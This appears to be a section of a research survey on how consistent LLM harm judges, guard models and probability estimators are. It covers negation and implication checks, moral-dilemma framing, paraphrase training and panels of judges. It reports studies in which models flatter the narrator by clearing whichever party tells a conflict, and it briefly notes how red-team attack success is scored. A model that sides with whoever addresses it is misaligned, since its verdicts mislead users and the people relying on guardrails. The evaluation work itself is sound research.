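| A case and a worse version of it | The harm rating does not fall | A spill of 10 litres of solvent and a spill of 100 litres |
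| One conflict told by each party | The verdicts do not clear both parties if one did wrong | A tenant's and a landlord's account of the same dispute |
| A harmful case and a near-identical harmless one | The verdicts differ | Killing a person and killing a computer process |

The rules for negation and implication come from probability theory and have no exceptions. The other three depend on someone having judged the cases correctly. For example, a larger spill is worse only if everything else stays the same, including how quickly someone notices it, and both parties to a quarrel can be innocent.

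### An inconsistent estimate of injury

Every serious injury is an injury, so an action can't be more likely to cause a serious injury than to cause an injury of any kind. Suppose a harm estimator nevertheless gives 3% for "this action will cause a serious injury" and 2% for "this action will cause an injury". A guardrail with a threshold of 2.5% would then block the action if its developer asks about serious injuries and allow it if the developer asks about all injuries.

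The numbers don't show which answer is wrong. If the true chances are 1% for a serious injury and 2% for any injury, the guardrail that uses the estimate for serious injury blocks the action needlessly. If they are 3% and 8%, the guardrail that uses the estimate for any injury allows an action with more than three times the risk its threshold permits.

A coherent estimator can also lead to different decisions on the two questions. If it gives 1% for a serious injury and 4% for any injury, the guardrail blocks the action only when the developer asks about any injury. This difference is reasonable because the broader question covers more events, and the developer can set a higher threshold for it. An estimator that gives the narrower event a higher probability is incoherent whatever thresholds the developer chooses.

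### Opposite statements about a moral dilemma

The simplest way to test whether a model's verdicts are consistent is to ask whether it agrees with a statement and then whether it agrees with the opposite. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) did this with 16 models and 14 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model is given a statement that he should rob the store or a statement that he should not, and must choose "agree" or "disagree" before explaining its choice. Each model answered each version 30 times.

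Elkins and Chun count disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action, so the table converts their averages back into the models' actual answers. If a model always agrees with one wording and rejects the other, its rates of agreement with "should" and "should not" will add up to 100%.

| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (1 to 4 billion parameters) | 24% | 23% | 47% |
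| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models disagreed with each statement about three-quarters of the time. Elkins and Chun suggest that models react to words such as "rob" without fully processing "not", which would explain why the two rates are nearly equal. A habit of answering in the negative, like the one Cheung and colleagues found, would produce the same rates.

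Neither explanation fits every dilemma. In the robbery case, the small models agreed 52% of the time that the man should rob the store and never agreed that he should not. If they had ignored "not", the two rates would have been the same. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians, the small models always agreed that he should fire and always disagreed that he should not. Elkins and Chun describe these answers as ignoring the negation, but by their own measure the answers are perfectly consistent.

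The US models' answers to the robbery dilemma are the strangest. They agreed 40% of the time that the man should rob the store, but only 2% of the time that he should not. The format may explain some of this. The prompt contained no question and didn't define what the model was agreeing with, so a model could answer "disagree" to "should not rob the store" to express disapproval of robbery.

To check what the models meant, two annotators read 198 responses, including the explanations. Of the 102 verdicts that had been counted as endorsing the action, 39 came from responses that did not support it, including 25 that opposed it. After this correction, support for the action was 34% when the statement said "should" and 26% when it said "should not", which removed much of the apparent reversal. A model could justifiably disagree with both statements if it found the action permissible but not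 required, but the annotators found only one such response.

In 13% of the coded responses, the explanation contradicted the verdict. The rate was 32% for the small open models, 4.5% for the US models and 3% for the Chinese models. A correction in the explanation does little to help someone building a guardrail, because a guardrail acts only on the verdict.

Elkins and Chun also tested two longer phrasings, including "save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store". They measured the gap in endorsement between the phrasings each model endorsed most and least, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.18. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it, which suggests that reasoning makes judgments less sensitive to phrasing, although this is only one pair of models. The longer phrasings change the emphasis as well as the negation, so these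 scores don't measure the effect of negation alone.

### Both sides of the same conflict

A model's judgment may also favour whichever party tells the story. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" where readers had judged the narrator not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other party's point of view. Eleven models then had to judge, from each version separately, whether the narrator was at fault.

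In one pair of cases, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had insulted her. In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter "young and stupid" during an argument about birth control. GPT-4o judged that neither woman was wrong, while Gemini judged that only the mother was.

On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 65% for DeepSeek V3. Size made no consistent difference. Llama 3 8B cleared both parties in 68% of conflicts and Llama 3.3 70B in 67%.

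Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 of the pairs. They sent each pair through both the API, which developers use to build a model into their software, and the public app or website.

| Model | Both parties cleared, API | Both parties cleared, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
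| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Random variation can't explain differences this large. In the apps, 91% of pairs got the same result in all three runs, and setting the API's temperature to 0 hardly changed the rates for Gemini and Claude. Companies often add their own instructions to the consumer version, which may explain the gap, but the study couldn't isolate the cause. A developer using one of these models as a judge should therefore test it with the interface and instructions that the finished system will use.

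A model that clears both parties to a conflict may not be inconsistent. The forum has a label for conflicts in which no one is at fault, but the models could only blame or clear the narrator, so a model that thought no one was at fault had to clear both parties. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing conflicts in which readers had taken a side, but a model can disagree with those readers without contradicting itself.

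The score also doesn't separate favouring the speaker from general leniency. A judge that cleared everyone would score 100%, and one that blamed everyone would get a perfect 0%. Cheng and colleagues provide a partial test by also rewriting the posts in the third person, so that the model was no longer judging the person addressing it. The rate fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and it rose from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. These models were probably not just flattering the user. They may have been lenient in general or accepted whichever account they read.

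The rewritten posts are another weak point. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, found that 52% of the rewrites had lost important details. If the mother's version left out the insult, a judge could reasonably clear her. When Wang kept only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Wang also found a rate of 49% for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, compared with 66% for V3.

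The equivalent test for a harm estimator would have it estimate how badly the conflict hurt each person. The estimate for each person should be nearly the same whichever party describes the conflict, as long as both accounts contain the same facts. Unlike a test of blame verdicts, this test doesn't assume that exactly one party did wrong.

### Near-identical safe and unsafe requests

The tests so far look for verdicts that change when they should stay the same, or that clear too many people. A judge also has to change its verdict when a small edit to the text greatly changes the harm. XSTest, an early benchmark for this from 2023, contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and dangerous requests that resemble them.

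The usual scores on such a benchmark don't show how often a judge gets both requests in a pair right. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of the harmless requests and 90% of the dangerous ones. It gets 90% of the pairs right if its mistakes fall in the same pairs, but only 80% if they fall in different pairs. A judge that reacts only to words such as "kill" gives both requests in a pair the same verdict, so it gets half of the requests right but none of the pairs.

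Testing a model only on harmless requests doesn't show whether it can tell them from dangerous ones. Elkins and Chun mention OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests. A model that never refuses anything would score perfectly on those requests, so a tester also needs matching dangerous ones. Refusing a request is also different from judging it harmful, since a chatbot may refuse a request that it would label safe.

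The closest result for judges comes from Dev and colleagues' test of replies with reversed meanings, but the test was too small to reliably estimate how often judges fail.

### How a probability check works

Probabilities allow more precise tests than verdicts. Fluri and colleagues (2023) proposed testing whether a model's answers are logically consistent when no one can check whether they are correct, and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed simple checks such as negation. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into an automated test with ten kinds of check.

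The negation check starts with a question about a future event, including a date and exact rules for deciding the outcome. GPT-4o writes the opposite question, and another model call rejects the pair if the two sets of rules aren't true opposites. The tester then asks the model being tested each question separately, so it can't adjust one answer to fit the other.

Paleka and colleagues score the answers by treating the two probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculating how much a bettor could be sure of winning. In this market, a bettor who moves a probability from p to r earns ln(r/p) if the statement is true and ln((1−r)/(1−p)) if it is false. A negative result is a loss.

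Suppose the model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. The bettor moves these to about 45% and 55%. If the event happens, the bettor loses 0.107 on the first statement and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't happen, the bettor gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way. In general, if the model gives p to the event and q to its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is:

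score = −2 ln(√(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q))

The score is 0 when p and q add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation, which allows for small random differences between answers. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, often exceeded this limit:

| Check | Questions from prediction sites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
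| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Implication | 27% | 18% |

The model failed the negation check about as often as the paraphrase check, so the word "not" probably wasn't the main problem. Its probabilities seem to have varied too much from one question to the next, however the questions were related. The implication check is easier to pass, so its lower failure rate doesn't mean that the model was better at implication. That check only requires the probabilities to be in the right order, and random variation rarely reverses the order of 20% and 60%, whereas negation and paraphrase require an exact match.

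### The check at low probabilities

Paleka and colleagues chose their cut-off with events such as elections in mind. For rare harms, it passes inconsistencies that would change a guardrail's decision. If an estimator assigns a probability of 3% to "this action will injure someone" and 94% to "this action will injure no one", the score is about 0.005, so the pair passes. But the second answer implies a 6% chance of injury. A guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 5% chance of injury would allow this one based on the first answer and block it based on the second.

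The earlier example, with 3% for a serious injury and 2% for any injury, also passes, because the same betting method gives it a score of about 0.001, a tenth of the cut-off. With any injury at 2%, the estimate for a serious injury would have to be nearly 6% to count as a violation. The score is more sensitive near 0 and 1 than a simple difference would be, but a guardrail for rare harms still needs a much stricter limit and enough repeated runs to tell a real inconsistency from noise.

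### Newer tests of negation

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model built to answer a question with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. They used 160 texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. For example, a statement could follow from a passage, contradict it or do neither. They asked the models whether each label was correct and, separately, whether it was not.

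They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways. They asked the model to write down a probability, and they also compared the raw scores for "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer, much as researchers do with guard models.

| System | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | Both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probability | 0.122 | 1.05 | 11.9% |
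| Qwen3.8-27B, first-word probability | 0.293 | 0.74 | 41.7% |

When its judgments were read from the probabilities of the first word of its answer, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A guardrail using this method might allow an action after a "no" to "is this harmful?" but block the same action after a "no" to "is this not harmful?" Asking Qwen to write out a probability instead more than halved the average distance from consistency, so part of the inconsistency came from the method rather than the model's understanding of the text.

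Jev was much more consistent, but its violations were still about five times as large as random variation between runs would produce. When asked about a text's three labels one at a time, it also gave them probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, although only one label could be correct. Li and colleagues cite another test in which Jev gave its probabilities in steps of 0.01 and never returned 0 in 2.4 million answers. An estimator limited to those answers can't distinguish a harm with a 1-in-1,000 chance from one with a 1-in-100 chance.

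Results vary widely between models. Li and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to almost exactly 1. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that models from several families often failed a negation test based on word probabilities, and that larger models were not always more consistent.

### Consistent errors in one direction

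Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked models for the probabilities of complementary events, which should sum to 1, but measured only the size of the errors. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, also recorded their direction. They gave 16 models 60 short scenarios on topics such as exams, business and health, and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure.

For 14 models, the two answers added up to more than 100% on average, from about 104% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 117% for GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4 averaged 110%. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, at about 95%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 92%.

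Cho and Koshiyama call a sum above 100% optimistic and one below 100% pessimistic. The sum alone can't show either, because swapping the probabilities of success and failure leaves it unchanged. A model that gives 60% to success and 50% to failure may be overestimating success, failure or both. It is safer to conclude that most of these models give too high a probability to whatever outcome the question names.

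That tendency would make a harm estimator's results depend on how the question is worded. If its estimates of the chance of harm and the chance of safety add up to 110%, its direct estimate of harm is 10 percentage points higher than the one implied by its estimate of safety. The scenarios were written to have reasonable answers between 20% and 80%, so the gap could be smaller for rare harms.

The models were inconsistent only when they had to estimate a probability themselves. When the scenario stated the probability, for example an acceptance rate of 25%, they repeated that number. A test with stated probabilities would therefore make the models seem more reliable than they are.

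Training a model to be a chatbot seems to affect the direction. Cho and Koshiyama compared versions of the same models before and after this training. The average sum rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs. The effect therefore depends on how a developer trains its models, so no single correction would work for all of them.

### Making a case worse

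Cho and Koshiyama also tested Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on implication and on what they call dose-response. Implication requires that "A and B" never be given a higher probability than "A" alone, and the models rarely violated this, in 0% to 10% of tests. Dose-response requires that stronger evidence for an outcome raise its probability, but the models' probabilities moved in the wrong direction in 27% to 47% of tests.

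This is the closest available evidence on whether a harm rating rises when a case gets worse, and it is discouraging. On average, though, the models responded correctly to strong evidence. Adding one favourable sentence, such as that a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry, raised GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet's estimates of success by 13 to 15 points. An unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10 points. The reversals may therefore be concentrated where the evidence changes only slightly. Random variation would also cause some of them, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.0, which can easily switch the order of two nearly equal estimates.

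Almost none of this work tests judgments of harm. The probability tests concern elections, exams, new businesses and the relation between two texts, while the verdict tests concern blame and what someone should do. Most of the tests also use events with moderate probabilities, but a guardrail would often have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk. Running the same checks on harm would be inexpensive. A tester could ask an estimator for the probabilities of serious injury, any injury and no injury for thousands of proposed actions, then add an aggravating detail to each action and ask again.

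### What passing and failing a check prove

When two probabilities break a rule, at least one is wrong, and the size of the violation sets a minimum for their total error. If the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.2 instead of 1, the two errors must total at least 0.2, or an average of 0.1 per answer. The sums of Qwen's first-word probabilities missed 1 by 0.293 on average, so its average error was at least 0.147 per answer. Jev's minimum average error is 0.032. The real errors may be much larger, and the check doesn't show which answer to correct.

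Passing a consistency check proves much less, because wrong answers can be perfectly consistent with one another. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes their negation and paraphrase checks. They found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate forecasters, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 when they combined all ten checks, but stronger models are generally better at both. Scores on the negation check alone had correlations with accuracy of 0.60 and 0.67 on questions from prediction sites, but the correlations were slightly negative on news questions.

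An estimator can pass consistency checks by giving every harm a probability of 0% and every statement that no harm will occur a probability of 100%, just as a judge can pass by labeling everything safe. The estimator's answers obey the rules for negation and implication, and its ratings never fall when a case gets worse. Testing it on pairs of nearly identical safe and unsafe cases would reveal the problem, but someone has to know which case in each pair is harmful.

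## Can harm judgments be made steadier, and does that make them more accurate?

A remedy for unsteady harm judgments has to make verdicts change less often and make more of them correct. It can do the first without the second because a judge's error has two parts. Most remedies reduce the part that varies with the wording or from run to run. The other part is the same every time, such as a tendency to flag any text that mentions ammunition, and removing it takes new information about what is harmful.

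### Training a guard model to score paraphrases alike

In one test, a guard model gave the reply "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and the reply "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both replies are refusals and therefore safe, but with a threshold of 0.5 the guard would label the second unsafe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos tried to remove such differences with extra training that needs no human labels. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrased chatbot replies and discarded the paraphrases it classified as having a different meaning. The guard model scored every paraphrase in a set, and the training then moved the set's scores towards a shared target.

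The choice of target matters a great deal. If five paraphrases get safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.90, their mean is 0.47 and their median is 0.30. Pinneri and Louizos's own method first converts the scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and checks whether they trail off in one direction. Here they trail off upwards, because two wordings are rated much safer than the rest, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.25. If the scores trail off downwards, the target is the 75th percentile, and if they are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th. This pulls a skewed set towards its main cluster and gives the unusual scores little weight.

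The table shows results for six guard models. The flip rate here is the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase changed the label, so it is higher than the share of all verdicts that changed. Accuracy and calibration error come from BeaverTails.

| Guard model | Flip rate | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 25.6 → 18.3 |
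| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 28.3 → 18.5 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 8.7 → 12.7 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 4.7 → 8.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 48.3 → 44.4 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 48.3 → 42.3 |

Flips fell by 59% on average, while accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points (a relative gain of about 2.5%, which is the figure the paper reports). ShieldGemma 2B afterward had the lowest flip rate of the six but was still wrong on about half of the replies, in a task with two possible answers.

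The flip rates also make the benefit look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Each rate gives equal weight to three groups of replies: those the guard had confidently called saf, those it had confidently called unsafe, and those in between. Most everyday replies would presumably fall in the first group, where fewer than 1% flipped even before training.

Pinneri and Louizos report that the training improved calibration by up to 40%, although the largest improvement in their main table is 35%. Calibration got worse for both Granite models, which had been the best calibrated before it. Pinneri and Louizos also tested the reverse, that better calibration reduces flips. Their method, temperature scaling, divides every log-odds by a constant chosen on labelled data. With a constant of 5, the two refusals above would score 0.69 and 0.48 instead of 0.98 and 0.41. The scores are closer together,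 but the second refusal is still labelled unsafe, because dividing log-odds by 5 never changes their sign. ShieldGemma's reported flip rate on ambiguous replies fell from 50% to 3% because the scaling moved other replies, which flipped less often, into the ambiguous group, not because flips disappeared.

Making guards steadier can make them less accurate. Pinneri and Louizos tried two simpler training targets, the mean and the median, and both lowered accuracy. With the mean, the three smaller guards flipped on only 3% of ambiguous replies, compared with 32% under the pair's own method, but accuracy fell by about 1% instead of rising by 2%. Training on the mean had pushed scores upwards until the guards called nearly everything safe.

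Their own target has a similar weakness in principle, because it comes from the guard's existing scores. If the guard scores most paraphrases of a harmful reply as safe, training pushes it to score the rest as safe too. The paraphrases were also unreliable. When Pinneri and Louizos tested Qwen's filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning, though stricter settings did better. One of their examples pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows authorised people in. Training a guard to score such pairs alike trains it to ignore real differences in meaning.

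The gains carried over only partly to styles not included in the training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Flips became less common for all six models when the original reply was confidently rated unsafe, but more common for three of them when it was confidently rated safe. For Granite Guardian 8B, the flip rate on replies confidently rated safe rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

### Asking in several wordings

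A developer who can't retrain the judge can ask it the same question in several wordings and average the answers. Suppose each answer equals the true probability plus a bias *b* that all wordings share, plus a deviation of its own. If the deviations are independent and have variance σ², then for *k* wordings:

average answer = truth + b + average deviation

variance of the average = σ² / k

Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing harm and a judge overestimates that chance by 8 points on average. If its answers vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 12 points, a single wording gives 18%, plus or minus 12, and the average of nine wordings is 18%, plus or minus 4. Averaging more wordings brings the estimate closer to 18% but doesn't remove the 8-point bias.

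Repeating a single prompt does even less. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes averaging eight scores from the same prompt, which reduces random variation between runs. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording, because the wording is the same for all eight scores.

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested averaging on safety judgments. They asked seven small and medium-sized models that accept images whether an input was unsafe, using 15 wordings of the same question. They scored the models' probabilities by log loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A model that always answers 50% has a log loss of 0.69. Confident mistakes score much worse, with a loss of 4.6 when the model gives the correct label 1%.

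The table averages the seven models' results. "Calibrated" means that human labels from the first benchmark were used to adjust the scores.

| Method | Questions per input | Log loss, first benchmark | Log loss, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording picked at random | 1 | 1.22 | 1.53 |
| Average of 15 wordings | 15 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Best wording, calibrated | 1 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Average of 15 wordings, calibrated | 15 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
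| Always 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Averaging the probabilities a model gave under different wordings roughly halved the log loss, and three wordings were typically enough for 60% of the improvement. In 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the average had a lower log loss than the wording that was best in hindsight. Much of the improvement comes from reducing overconfidence. If an image is unsafe, and one wording puts the probability of that at 99% and another at 1%, their log losses average 2.3, but the log loss of their average, 50%, is 0.69.

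On the second benchmark, the plain average did worse than answering 50% every time, although it still ranked inputs by risk to some extent. On the benchmark the human labels came from, the labels helped more than extra wordings did. On the other benchmark, the calibrated average beat the calibrated single wording for six of the seven models, so asking in several wordings seems most useful when the new cases differ from the labelled ones. Weng, Li and Martin set thresholds to flag at most 5% of safe inputs on the first benchmark, but on the second benchmark every method exceeded that limit on average.

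The spread in an input's scores across wordings can also help identify likely errors. Inputs whose scores varied most were misclassified more often in all 14 combinations. However, a score's closeness to 0.5 was usually a better guide to which inputs a system should leave undecided.

Asking 15 times takes much more compute than asking once. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a selective scheme that gives more weight to judgments that stay the same across wordings. It kept 86% of the robustness of using five wordings, with about twice the compute of one prompt instead of five times. The judges in that study rated dialogue, answers and summaries, not harm, and robustness here means agreement between wordings, which doesn't measure whether the judgments are right.

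A more cautious rule is to flag a case if any wording flags it. This catches harm that only one wording reveals, but the false alarms add up. If each of ten independent wordings flags 5% of harmless cases, the share that at least one of them flags is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

If ten wordings each flag 5% of harmless cases independently, then counting a case as harmful when any wording flags it produces false alarms on 40% of harmless cases. Keeping the total at 5% would require each wording to flag only 0.5% of harmless cases, which would make each one worse at catching harm. Requiring two flags out of ten instead lowers the false alarms from 40% to 8.6%, and requiring three lowers them to 1.2%. Real wordings are not independent, because the same model judges them all, so the any-flag rule would raise fewer false alarms than this but also catch less additional harm.

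Safety tests of chatbots often apply the any-flag rule without treating it as a choice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that they usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of the replies it produced, so an attack that tries hundreds of variants gets hundreds of chances at a false alarm. In one example, such an attack had looked strongest but came last after a correction for the judge's false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

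### Narrower criteria and fixed rubrics

Some instability comes from vague instructions, which averaging doesn't make clearer. Some evidence suggests that concrete criteria help. When Subasic and colleagues reworded their judge prompts, agreement between wordings (kappa) averaged 0.47 for whether an answer was correct and 0.69 for whether the source text supported it. For more subjective qualities, such as whether a reply was interesting, kappa was between 0.26 and 0.39.

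*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) goes further with RULERS, a method that fixes the interpretation of a rubric in advance. A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist, which the software reuses unchanged for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites passages as evidence. A program checks those passages against the text where it can. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored texts converts the marks into a score on the scale the human scorers used.

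Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Task | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
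| Text written from structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The middle column shows results for direct scoring calibrated on the same 200 human-scored texts. Calibration alone accounts for between a third and just over half of the improvement, depending on the task. For summaries, the remaining advantage of RULERS is within the margin of error. With two Llama models as judges, other methods scored higher than RULERS on summaries.

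Agreement with people also stayed fairly steady when Hong and colleagues reordered or reworded the rubric, so RULERS appears to improve both steadiness and accuracy. None of the tasks involved harm, though, and a locked checklist keeps any flaws in the original rubric. For example, a checklist based on Zhang's definition of harm would have to specify whether song lyrics count. The judge would then apply that rule to every song, so its verdicts would be steady even if most people rejected the rule.

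Splitting harm into separate criteria is not enough to make judgments consistent either. The judges that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found inconsistent used several safety criteria instead of a single safe-or-unsafe question, though some of those criteria were imprecise.

### Panels of judges

Another approach is to let several models vote, in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. How far they do depends on the correlation between the mistakes. If *k* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

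effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

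The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer can't identify the best judge without labelled cases, and the nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first dataset, so a panel is a reasonable choice when there are no labels. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including some that used the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

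Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of this quality would almost never all be wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same problem in a panel of ten open models that compared pairs of answers. The ten models together provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and neither mixing model families nor varying prompt style removed the shared errors.

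Those tasks don't involve harm, and the few results on safety labels vary widely. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority of five models matched the majority of three people 92.2% of the time. Kappa for the "harmful" label was 0.78, close to the overall 0.84 among the people. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven safety judges had a kappa of only about 0.23, which fell to 0.095 for attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. To deal with this disagreement, the study kept only replies flagged by no judge or by at least five. This produces cleaner labels for research but leaves out the borderline replies, for which a panel would be most useful.

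### Correcting for the judge's errors with human labels

Human labels can reveal the shared part of the error that averaging and voting leave in place. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that medical researchers have long used for imperfect diagnostic tests. People label a sample of cases, which shows what share of harmful replies the judge catches (*c*) and what share of harmless replies it flags by mistake (*a*). If the judge flags a share *f* of all replies, the share that is really harmful is:

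h = (f − a) / (c − a)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and flags 30% of harmless ones. If it flags 36% of a chatbot's replies, the formula estimates that (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 10%, are harmful. The raw figure is more than three times as high. If 90% of a chatbot's replies were harmful, the same judge would flag only 84% and understate the harm.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labelled cases make the uncertainty interval narrower than 10 percentage points. The example is favourable because the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. If the same judge flagged half of all replies, their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide with 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled cases.

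The correction remains valid when harmful replies are rarer in ordinary use than in the labelled sample, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. A new style of attack or a new topic can change those rates. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which calibrates a judge separately for different groups of cases, similarly warns that groups missing from the labelled data may get no protection.

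The correction also doesn't change individual verdicts. If the judge flagged 36% of the replies, the correction can show that about 10% are harmful, but not which of the flagged replies are harmful. That is enough for comparing chatbots, but it doesn't help with a decision about one reply.

Human labels contain mistakes too. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers who saw neither verdict relabelled all 84 replies on which the judge and the first human label had disagreed, and they reversed 18 of the human labels. Because there were only two possible labels, each reversal made the human label match the judge's, so this kind of check can only raise the judge's measured agreement with the human labels. Replies that both the judge and the first person had misjudged were never reviewed.

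### Consistency without better judgment

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tests most directly whether steadier judgments are better. The three Google DeepMind researchers wanted to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that the two duties in each could not both be fulfilled. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from each of five ethical viewpoints. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the preference changed with the order. The training rewarded the kinds of argument that won.

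Training made the model more decisive. It used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, and its advice became much more direct. The table shows how it performed on tests not used in training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepts the way the user has framed the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
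| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The order of the options should never affect the verdict, so the first row shows a real improvement in consistency. None of the other rows shows a clear improvement. The second and third rows use posts from ELEPHANT. The fall in accuracy on fables is small but larger than chance would explain.

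The figures for accepting the user's framing are the least certain, because the model scored its own replies. When a larger model, Gemma-4 31B, scored them, the share that accepted the framing also rose, by 4.3 points, but from 54.3% of the original replies rather than 5.2%. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size.

After training, the model gave steadier verdicts but became less consistent at the closely related task of comparing arguments written by people. Its preference between two arguments depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. A developer therefore can't infer one kind of stability from another.

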